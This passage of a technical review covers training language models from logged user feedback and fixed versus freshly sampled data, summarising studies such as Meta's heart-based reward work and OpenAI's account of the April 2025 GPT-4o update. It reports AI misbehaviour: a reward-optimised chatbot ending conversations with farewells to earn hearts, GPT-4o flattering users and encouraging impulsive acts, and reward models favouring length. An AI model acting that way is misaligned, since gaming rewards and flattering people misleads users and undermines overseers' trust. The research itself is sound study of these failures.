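Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, with PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO's responses beat KTO's 63.4% of the time with a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter model. They tried three values of β for KTO and used a default value for DRO.

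DRO used each response's score, while KTO used only whether the score was above the average of its batch. Some of DRO's advantage may therefore come from the finer ratings, which a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions would not contain. The models were also small, and DRO's advantage shrank as model size increased.

A test within DRO gives more direct evidence for the baseline. The trained model beat the starting model 76.6% of the time when V could vary, compared with 72.1% when V had a single value for the whole batch. The gain requires a second network, since the win rate fell below 58% when one network produced both π and V.

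### Outcomes as a causal question

KTO and DRO use the recorded ratings as they are. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) ask whether the text caused the rating. On a social media site, people who enjoy hate speech are more likely both to read it and to rate it highly. A model trained on such ratings would be tuned as if hateful text pleased readers in general, although it mainly pleases those who seek it out.

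Their remedy is to use data in which researchers assigned texts to readers at random. They then maximise a weighted estimate of the average outcome, a method they call causal preference optimisation. A doubly robust version adds a model ĝ that predicts the outcome from the text:

(1/n) Σᵢ ( π(yᵢ) / μ(yᵢ) ) ( rᵢ − ĝ(yᵢ) ) + (1/m) Σⱼ ( π(ỹⱼ) / π₀(ỹⱼ) ) ĝ(ỹⱼ).

The texts ỹⱼ come from a fixed language model π₀, so training needs no new samples as π changes, but the second sum has its own importance weights. Lin and colleagues show that the outcome model reduces variance if it predicts reasonably well and m is much larger than n.

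Lin and colleagues argue that the first sum corrects any error in ĝ because the propensities in a randomised experiment are known. But random assignment sets only the chance that a reader receives each text in the collection. A new sentence had no chance of appearing, so a model that writes new text breaks the positivity assumption. In their experiments, they estimate μ with a language model fine-tuned on the collection. This gives new sentences some probability, but the propensities are no longer exact.

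They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two datasets. In one, annotators marked online comments as hateful or not. In the other, people read short texts about the 2019–2020 Hong Kong protests and rated how far the United States should support Hong Kong. GPT-4 judged 2,000 pairs of outputs for each comparison. The table gives win rates, with margins of error of about 2 percentage points.

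| Rival | Weighted, hate speech | Doubly robust, hate speech | Weighted, Hong Kong | Doubly robust, Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the texts | 51.7% | 52.4% | 52.8% | 47.7% |
| Outcome model alone | 53.8% | 56.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |

The gains are small, and the doubly robust version did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the Hong Kong data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the outcome model added noise because the ratings there were too hard to predict. People also barely agree on what GPT-4 was asked to judge. In a check on 200 Hong Kong examples, agreement between human annotators was only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

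They also trained the Hong Kong outcome model on ratings with reversed signs, to imitate severe confounding. As expected, the method that relied on the outcome model alone got worse, losing to the version trained on correct ratings 54.6% of the time. The doubly robust method got better, and its version trained on correct ratings won only 45.6% of the time. Double robustness can explain why bad ratings would do no harm, but not this improvement. The result suggests that the outcome model added little of value even when trained on correct ratings.

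### Who reacts and who stays silent

A chatbot's log has less of the confounding that worries Lin and colleagues, because the model samples the response. This holds only if the log keeps all the text the model received, including any stored memories about the user. However, users decide whether to react, which creates a missing-data problem.

Suppose two ways of answering a prompt, A and B, satisfy 50% and 70% of users. If everyone were equally likely to rate a response, the log would be smaller but unbiased. But if satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 5%, the share of positive ratings falls to 17% for A and 32% for B. Both figures are far too low, but B still ranks first because the ratio of positive to negative ratings shrinks by the same factor for both.

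Ranking responses by reactions can reverse their order by satisfaction when satisfied users are more likely to react to some responses than to others. Suppose response A is warm and satisfies 50% of its readers, while response B is accurate but dry and satisfies 70%. If only satisfied readers click a heart, and 2% of them do so for A but 0.5% for B, then A earns hearts from 1% of its readers and B from 0.35%. A reward model trained on hearts would correctly predict that A earns more of them, but a developer who used it to find the response that satisfies more users would choose the wrong one.

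A larger log would not reveal the mistake. If 1% of users react with a heart, it might be that half the users are satisfied and 2% of those react, or that all of them are satisfied and 1% react. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". Importance weights correct for how often the old model chose a response, but correcting this mistake requires the user's chance of reacting given what they thought, which no log records. A developer could ask a random sample of users for ratings, which would help to the extent that those users answer.

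### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on reactions from Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to add a heart, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with users coming back. When the share of hearted messages on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, so they don't show that earning more hearts would keep more users.

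Han and colleagues trained the reward model, built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the response. They labelled a response 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not, so a lack of reaction counted as negative. Because they also raised the share of hearted responses to 10%, the model's scores overstate the actual chance of a heart, though they are useful for ranking.

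Reactions to single responses can train a reward model almost as well as comparisons between pairs. In a separate test on a public preference dataset, Han and colleagues kept one response from each pair and labelled it good or bad. The reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two responses was only about 3% lower than with training on pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

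They then checked whether the heart model could predict live results. Ten earlier versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the model scored the answers. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rates that Meta had measured in A/B tests. But nobody had optimised those versions for hearts, so the correlation does not show that the score would be reliable for a version trained to raise it, which could be overoptimised.

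Next, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote four new responses to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward, under a KL penalty. Only the reward models learned from a fixed log. One scored responses for hearts, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each on its own set of prompts. Han and colleagues varied the weight on hearts and tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

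| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the live rates. Each prediction falls within the 95% confidence interval for the corresponding live gain, roughly 1–19% and 19–37%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every prompt as independent although one user may send many. On this evidence, the heart model remained predictive of live rates under moderate optimisation, but two versions are too few to say how far this result generalises.

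The clearer failure was in what hearts measure, since users often add one as they leave. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The optimised models became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to close conversations. In one example, the moderate version answered a greeting with a farewell. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn, and Han and colleagues give "Bye! Sending Love!" as an example. The log also had a gap in coverage. Farewells in it usually follow a user's own farewell, so the reward model would have had few examples of a goodbye in the middle of a conversation.

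Farewells probably explain little of the 28% gain. If they kept earning hearts at twice the average rate, the extra farewells would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer tone may matter more. Han and colleagues found that the heart model was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. It also sometimes penalised proper refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped.

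They relied on the helpfulness and safety rewards to limit these effects and considered the moderate version a good balance. They also suggested rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, because with a weighted sum, enough hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer.

### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached users in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

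The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

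The case is still useful as evidence about the reward signal. Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The A/B test measured thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which are much the same kind of signal as the new reward. Even a perfect off-policy estimate of those measures would have favoured the update, because they did not capture the harm.

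The case is much less informative about offline learning, because the model did not learn a policy directly from a fixed log. It wrote new responses during reinforcement learning, and reward signals scored them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that missing propensities or poor coverage caused the problem. Pessimism about rarely seen responses would not have helped if the log contained many flattering responses that users had rated highly.

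### Follow-up messages and edits

Users also reveal their opinion of a response in what they write next, for example by rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake or saying thanks. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such messages in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. In the 108 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

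Extracting this signal is difficult. When GPT-4o-mini searched whole conversations for feedback, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged did not contain any. Praise can also be misleading. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found users praising the model for complying with improper requests, so a method that reinforces every praised response would also reinforce that compliance.

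Their training experiments had mixed results. They applied KTO to responses that had drawn praise or complaints. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new responses for ordinary fine-tuning, either from the original prompt alone or with the user's complaint as a guide. The table shows the results of training on WildChat. MT-Bench contains short test questions written by people, and WildBench contains longer requests from real users.

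| | Vicuna 7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna 7B, WildBench | Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | Mistral 7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New responses, random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New responses, prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New responses guided by the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

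Using the content of the complaint gave the best MT-Bench scores but did worse on WildBench than ignoring it. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests are already well specified, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Much of the improvement came from the stronger model that wrote the new responses, since even random prompts produced large gains for Mistral.

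An edit is more specific than a complaint because it shows which words the user wanted to change. The edited text and the original form a natural preference pair. However, the logging policy did not generate the edited text, so the probability it assigns to that text is not the propensity a weighted method needs. Liu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gao and co-authors that infers users' preferences from their edits, but note that most methods based on such signals apply only to particular tasks.

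Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid classifying the follow-up at all. Their method shows the model the user's next message, o, and checks how this changes the probability of each token in the earlier response. The token's advantage is

Aₜ = log π(yₜ | x, o, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns a lower probability to the extra words, so their advantages are negative and training makes them less likely. If the user's next message changes the subject instead, the probabilities stay almost the same and the model learns almost nothing from it.

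Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset filtered for signs of feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the responses, and the propensities of those responses were unavailable, so the researchers left out the importance weights. They acknowledge that this biases the objective. In preliminary tests, estimating the propensities with a model fine-tuned on the logged responses made no meaningful difference. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the same number of random WildChat conversations.

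| | AlpacaEval (general requests) | IFEval (following instructions) | Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| After filtered conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| After random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 |
| After filtered conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 |

Most scores rose, but mathematics and coding got worse for the smaller model and after training on random conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning on the logged responses cut the smaller model's AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains do not come from imitating those responses. The method seems to work best when the model is already good at interpreting what a follow-up implies about its answer.

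Missing replies are also a problem here. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to drop about 6,000 conversations in which the user never responded. Some of those users may have left because the first answer gave them what they needed, and others because it was useless.

The method also cannot distinguish a reasonable correction from an attempt to make the model misbehave. In tests with simulated users, a model that kept learning as it talked to one user adopted that user's preferred style within 50 exchanges, beating its original version more than 85% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could exploit the same process to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

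## Fixed data compared with fresh samples

Developers can generate new responses from a language model at any point during training. This takes only computing time, whereas collecting new human judgements is expensive. How much a model's performance suffers if it never learns from its own responses depends on what the fixed data lacks.

Researchers often call a method online whenever the model generates new responses, even if a reward model fitted to old comparisons provides all the scores. In bandit terms, such a method is still a direct method on a fixed log. It samples responses because summing the predicted rewards over every possible text is infeasible, and the samples add no new information about what people prefer.

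| Method | Responses used in training | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | recorded earlier | people, before training |
| PPO, or repeated rounds of DPO | new | usually a reward model fitted to earlier judgements |
| DPO with people judging every round | new | people, during training |

### The same labels, with and without sampling

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether sampling new responses helps when online and offline methods start from the same labelled data. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters to relabel pairs of responses in four public datasets. The offline method trained a policy on these pairs with the IPO loss. The online method fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label new pairs that the policy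 generated during training. It trained the policy on these new pairs with the same loss.

Training for longer moves a policy further from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. With both online and offline methods, quality rose and then fell as the divergence grew, as is usual in overoptimisation. The online method generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though only the offline method's settings were tuned for the comparison.

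One possible reason is that an online run covers a wider range of responses. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every labelled pair from an online run, shuffling them and training a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run, but the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over the original dataset, except on comparisons from Chat Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses only need to come from roughly the current version of the model.

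Using better responses in the offline data did not close the gap either. When the fully trained online policy wrote both responses in every pair, offline training barely improved on the starting model. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. Good responses seem to help little if they are far from what the model would write.

The offline policies correctly identified the winning response in a recorded pair 60–70% of the time, and the online policies did so less than half the time, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy at this task had little relation to response quality. Offline training often widened the gap between two responses by making both less likely. An online policy is trained only on responses it is currently likely to write, so each update acts directly on its own output.

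Tang and colleagues also replaced the IPO loss with ordinary fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. The gap remained on most datasets, but shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so coverage explains more of the gap with this loss than with IPO. The gap shrank only slowly as policies grew from 770 million parameters to 3 and 11 billion.

The online method received no new labels from the simulated raters, so the experiment supports fitting a preference model and sampling against it when a developer cannot buy new judgements. However, the raters were simulated, and the online method differed in using both a separate preference model and new responses.

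### Why sampling weakens the need for coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO and IPO can guarantee a good result only under a strict form of all-policy coverage, in which no policy can make a response more than C times as likely as π_ref does. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, so π_ref gives at least one of them a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less. C must therefore be at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which is so large that the condition never usefully holds for text.

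Their counterexample has three responses, and π_ref assigns nonzero probability to only two of them. Suppose that β is 0.1 and DPO's implicit reward is 0.05 too low for both. Each then gets exp(−0.5), or 61%, of the probability it should have, and the third response gets the remaining 39%. An equal shift in both rewards does not change the DPO loss. DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but training applies that penalty only to recorded responses, so the KL divergence from π_ref can still be infinite, as it is here.

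PPO applies the KL penalty to responses the policy generates. If the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R, the best policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R/β, because that policy must score at least as well as π_ref on the penalised objective. The data then need to cover only policies within that divergence. Both guarantees bound the shortfall on the penalised objective by a constant times C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the rewards on π_ref's responses. PPO's C is never larger than the C in the other guarantee, and may be far smaller.

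It may still be very large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20, while the divergence in the earlier example of overoptimisation was only 5.7. Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak to give a guarantee under single-policy coverage, which agrees with the argument behind χPO.

The analysis of PPO assumes a reward model fitted to the original comparisons. PPO's advantage therefore comes from new responses and bounded rewards, and requires no new judgements.

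Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which uses new responses without scoring them. It keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from responses the model writes during training. The penalty requires only the probabilities that π and π_ref give each response. If the model starts to write a response that is very unlikely under π_ref, the ratio π/π_ref is very large and the update makes that response less likely.

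| Summaries of Reddit posts | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| KL divergence, 1.4 billion | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| KL divergence, 2.8 billion | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO still won less often than PPO had in earlier work on the same task, so scoring the new responses seems to help, even with an old reward model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes another method that uses unlabelled responses from the current model, in this case to adjust the size of each update.

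### What new judgements add

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO when every round brings new responses and new judgements. The analysis assumes the Bradley–Terry model and policies that depend on a linear function of known features. In the worst case, any offline method needs about C/ε² pairs to reduce the error in the policy's parameters to ε, where C measures how poorly the starting model covers the best policy. DPO with new pairs every round needs about C × log(1/ε) pairs. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many pairs offline, but only a fixed number of extra rounds online.

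The first round moves the policy closer to the best one. The new policy's responses then cover the best policy better, so the next round of judgements is more informative. Each round still needs about C pairs, so poor initial coverage increases the amount of data needed even when new judgements are collected.

This fast rate depends on the source of the labels. If a reward model fitted to old comparisons labels every round, further rounds move the policy toward the responses that model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. The theorem therefore supports collecting new judgements, but its guarantee doesn't cover a developer who can only generate new text.

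### How often to refresh the responses

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that generates the responses receives the latest parameters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO. In the offline version, the starting model generated every response. In the semi-online versions, they updated this model every 5, 10 or 100 training steps, and in the online version after every step. They also tested GRPO with fresh responses.

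A program checked answers to mathematics problems, and an existing reward model scored responses to open-ended requests from WildChat. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
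| DPO, refresh every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refresh every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refresh every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline training achieved more than half of the online gain on Math500 but only about a quarter on AlpacaEval. Occasional refreshes recovered nearly all of the rest on most measures. The main exception was Arena-Hard, where refreshing every 10 steps scored much lower than online training with GPT-4o as the judge, but about the same with an earlier version of GPT-4. On open-ended requests, refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable to use with the chosen settings.

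All the versions used the same automatic judges and no new human labels. The offline responses came from the model's own starting version, so the gap cannot be due to another model's style. The mathematics result is more reliable than the result on open-ended requests, because the program compares each answer with a known solution. On open-ended requests, responses grew longer during training, probably because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which version of the model to keep.

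The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on new samples is also limited, because it has few chances to reinforce a desirable behaviour that the model rarely produces.

### Training on stale responses

Writing responses takes most of the computing time in reinforcement learning for language models, as *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) notes, so many systems train on older responses instead of waiting for fresh ones. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, train on such responses without importance weights. Their method, OAPL, minimises

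( β log( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) − ( r(x, y) − V̂(x) ) )²,

where π_old is the version that wrote the responses. This is essentially the DRO loss with π_old as the reference, but OAPL computes V from a group of K responses to the same prompt:

V̂(x) = β log( (1/K) Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ)/β) ).

On competition mathematics, OAPL beat GRPO even though OAPL refreshed its responses only every 50 updates, while GRPO used importance weights and responses that were at most one update old. OAPL also learned stably with a refresh every 100 updates.

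The programming test came much closer to offline learning. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and Ritter and colleagues discarded the problems it never solved. They trained the model for about 400 updates on the solutions to the remaining problems, had the updated model write solutions to 4,000 of the problems, and trained it again. The final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 responses, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. Ritter and colleagues reported that the largest lag was more than 400 updates.

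The comparison somewhat favours OAPL. DeepCoder's early responses had a lower length limit, and counting each of those as half lowers its total to about 580,000. Ritter and colleagues also reported the best of four saved versions of their model, and they could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score.

*KARL* (2026) used OAPL on larger models and reused each batch of responses across several training runs with different settings. Both projects show that one batch of responses can support a lot of training when reliable automatic rewards are available. They do not show that a reward model fitted to human judgements would be accurate enough to support as much reuse.

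Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, explain why leaving out the weights can work. Let A be the reward minus the baseline V̂, and let ρ be the ratio π/π_old for a response. The policy that OAPL aims for satisfies

log ρ + τρ = A/β,

where τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With τ = 0, this is the usual exponential solution. When A/β is 10, that solution makes a response 22,000 times as likely as before, but with τ = 1 the response becomes only 7.9 times as likely. The left-hand side with τ = 1 is the link function of χPO, so the squared loss can be pessimistic without an explicit chi-squared penalty.

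Whether it is pessimistic depends on the baseline. τ is positive only if exp(A/β) averages more than 1 over the old model's responses. If the baseline is too high, τ is negative and the policy is more aggressive than the exponential solution. Ritter and colleagues used a larger β for V̂ than for the rest of the loss, which lowers the baseline towards the average reward. Sakhi and colleagues instead subtract the average reward and add β. A/β then averages 1, so the average of exp(A/β) is at least e. In their experiments, this version was less sensitive to β than OAPL and more stable with older responses.

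Staleness can have drawbacks even when training is stable. In controlled runs, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that accepting older responses slowed early training.

### When stale samples speed learning

Older responses can also help. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study reward-weighted fine-tuning that refreshes the responses every S updates. If S is large, each stage roughly multiplies every action's probability by its mean reward and then rescales the probabilities.

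In the running example, a fixed log allows only the first stage, which raises B's probability to 13%. Collecting new responses and rewards allows further stages, each of which multiplies the odds of B by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. B's probability passes 50% after seven stages in total and 90% after 14.

Drawing fresh samples at every update can be much slower than using a fixed batch if the starting policy rarely takes the best action. The gradient follows the quickest immediate improvement, which may be to move probability from a bad action to the second-best one. That can make the best action even rarer, and the policy then takes a long time to learn it. A fixed batch avoids this problem because the best action gains the most from every completed stage.

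Wang and colleagues prove this difference for a bandit with one context and K actions, where the best action starts with a small probability x. Updating the samples at every step requires at least about x^−(K−1) steps, while using a suitable S, proportional to 1/x, requires about (1/x) log(1/x). With three actions and x = 0.001, ignoring constants, the first is a million steps and the second is about 7,000. In their simulations, S made little difference when the starting policy was strong.

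The theory assumes unlimited samples in each stage, and convergence to the best policy requires unlimited refreshes. It supports refreshing the samples infrequently, but not skipping refreshes entirely. Each refresh also needs rewards for the new responses. A developer without new judgements would have to predict these rewards.

Batched contextual bandits fall between learning from fixed data and learning from fresh samples. The learner chooses actions for a whole batch of contexts before it sees any of their rewards, then updates its policy. A fixed log is the extreme case of a single batch. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, based a simple training method on this setting, with 32 prompts per batch, one response per prompt, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

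In one study, researchers trained three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. The simple method, which used the raw reward, raised test accuracy by 0 to 60 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Replacing the raw reward with GRPO's advantage added 0 to 10 points. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 1 to 64 added a further 4 to 17 points, and a larger batch added 0 to 5.

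The advantage had only a small effect in this batched training, but the choice of baseline matters a great deal with logged data. Findings about such design choices may therefore not carry over from batched training to a fixed log, even though both are contextual bandit problems.

### When the log is all there is

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) separate the two differences that Tang and colleagues' comparison combined. They trained models on conversations labelled by a simulated rater and found that a separate preference model matched the rater's preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did, even when both started from the same model and used the same data.

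DP3O uses this preference model without generating any responses. It first fits the model to the recorded pairs, then trains the policy on the same pairs with a target that mixes the recorded choice and the model's prediction. If the model gives the recorded winner a 70% chance, and the choice and prediction are weighted equally, the target is 85%, compared with 100% in ordinary DPO.

The table compares average win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues reversed some of the preferences at random.

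| | Training hours | Original labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.92 | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 1.55 | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Three rounds of DPO with new responses | 2.67 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With the original labels, DP3O closed half of the gap between DPO and the version with new responses. Training on a strictly fixed log can therefore work better than it does with DPO. The gains were smaller for larger models trained on UltraFeedback. DP3O raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 15.1% to 17.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it did not improve on DPO's MT-Bench scores.

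Sampling new responses lost its advantage when 45% of preferences were reversed, and repeated rounds of it made the policy much worse than training once on the noisy log. Reversing that many preferences turns even a unanimous choice into a 55 to 45 split, so the preference model learns little. In each round, that model picks the best and worst of several new responses, and DPO trains on its choices as if they were certain.

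A developer can partly check for this danger by testing the preference model on pairs kept out of training. At that level of noise, no model could predict more than 55% of the recorded choices. A good score is less reassuring, because Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the recorded data.
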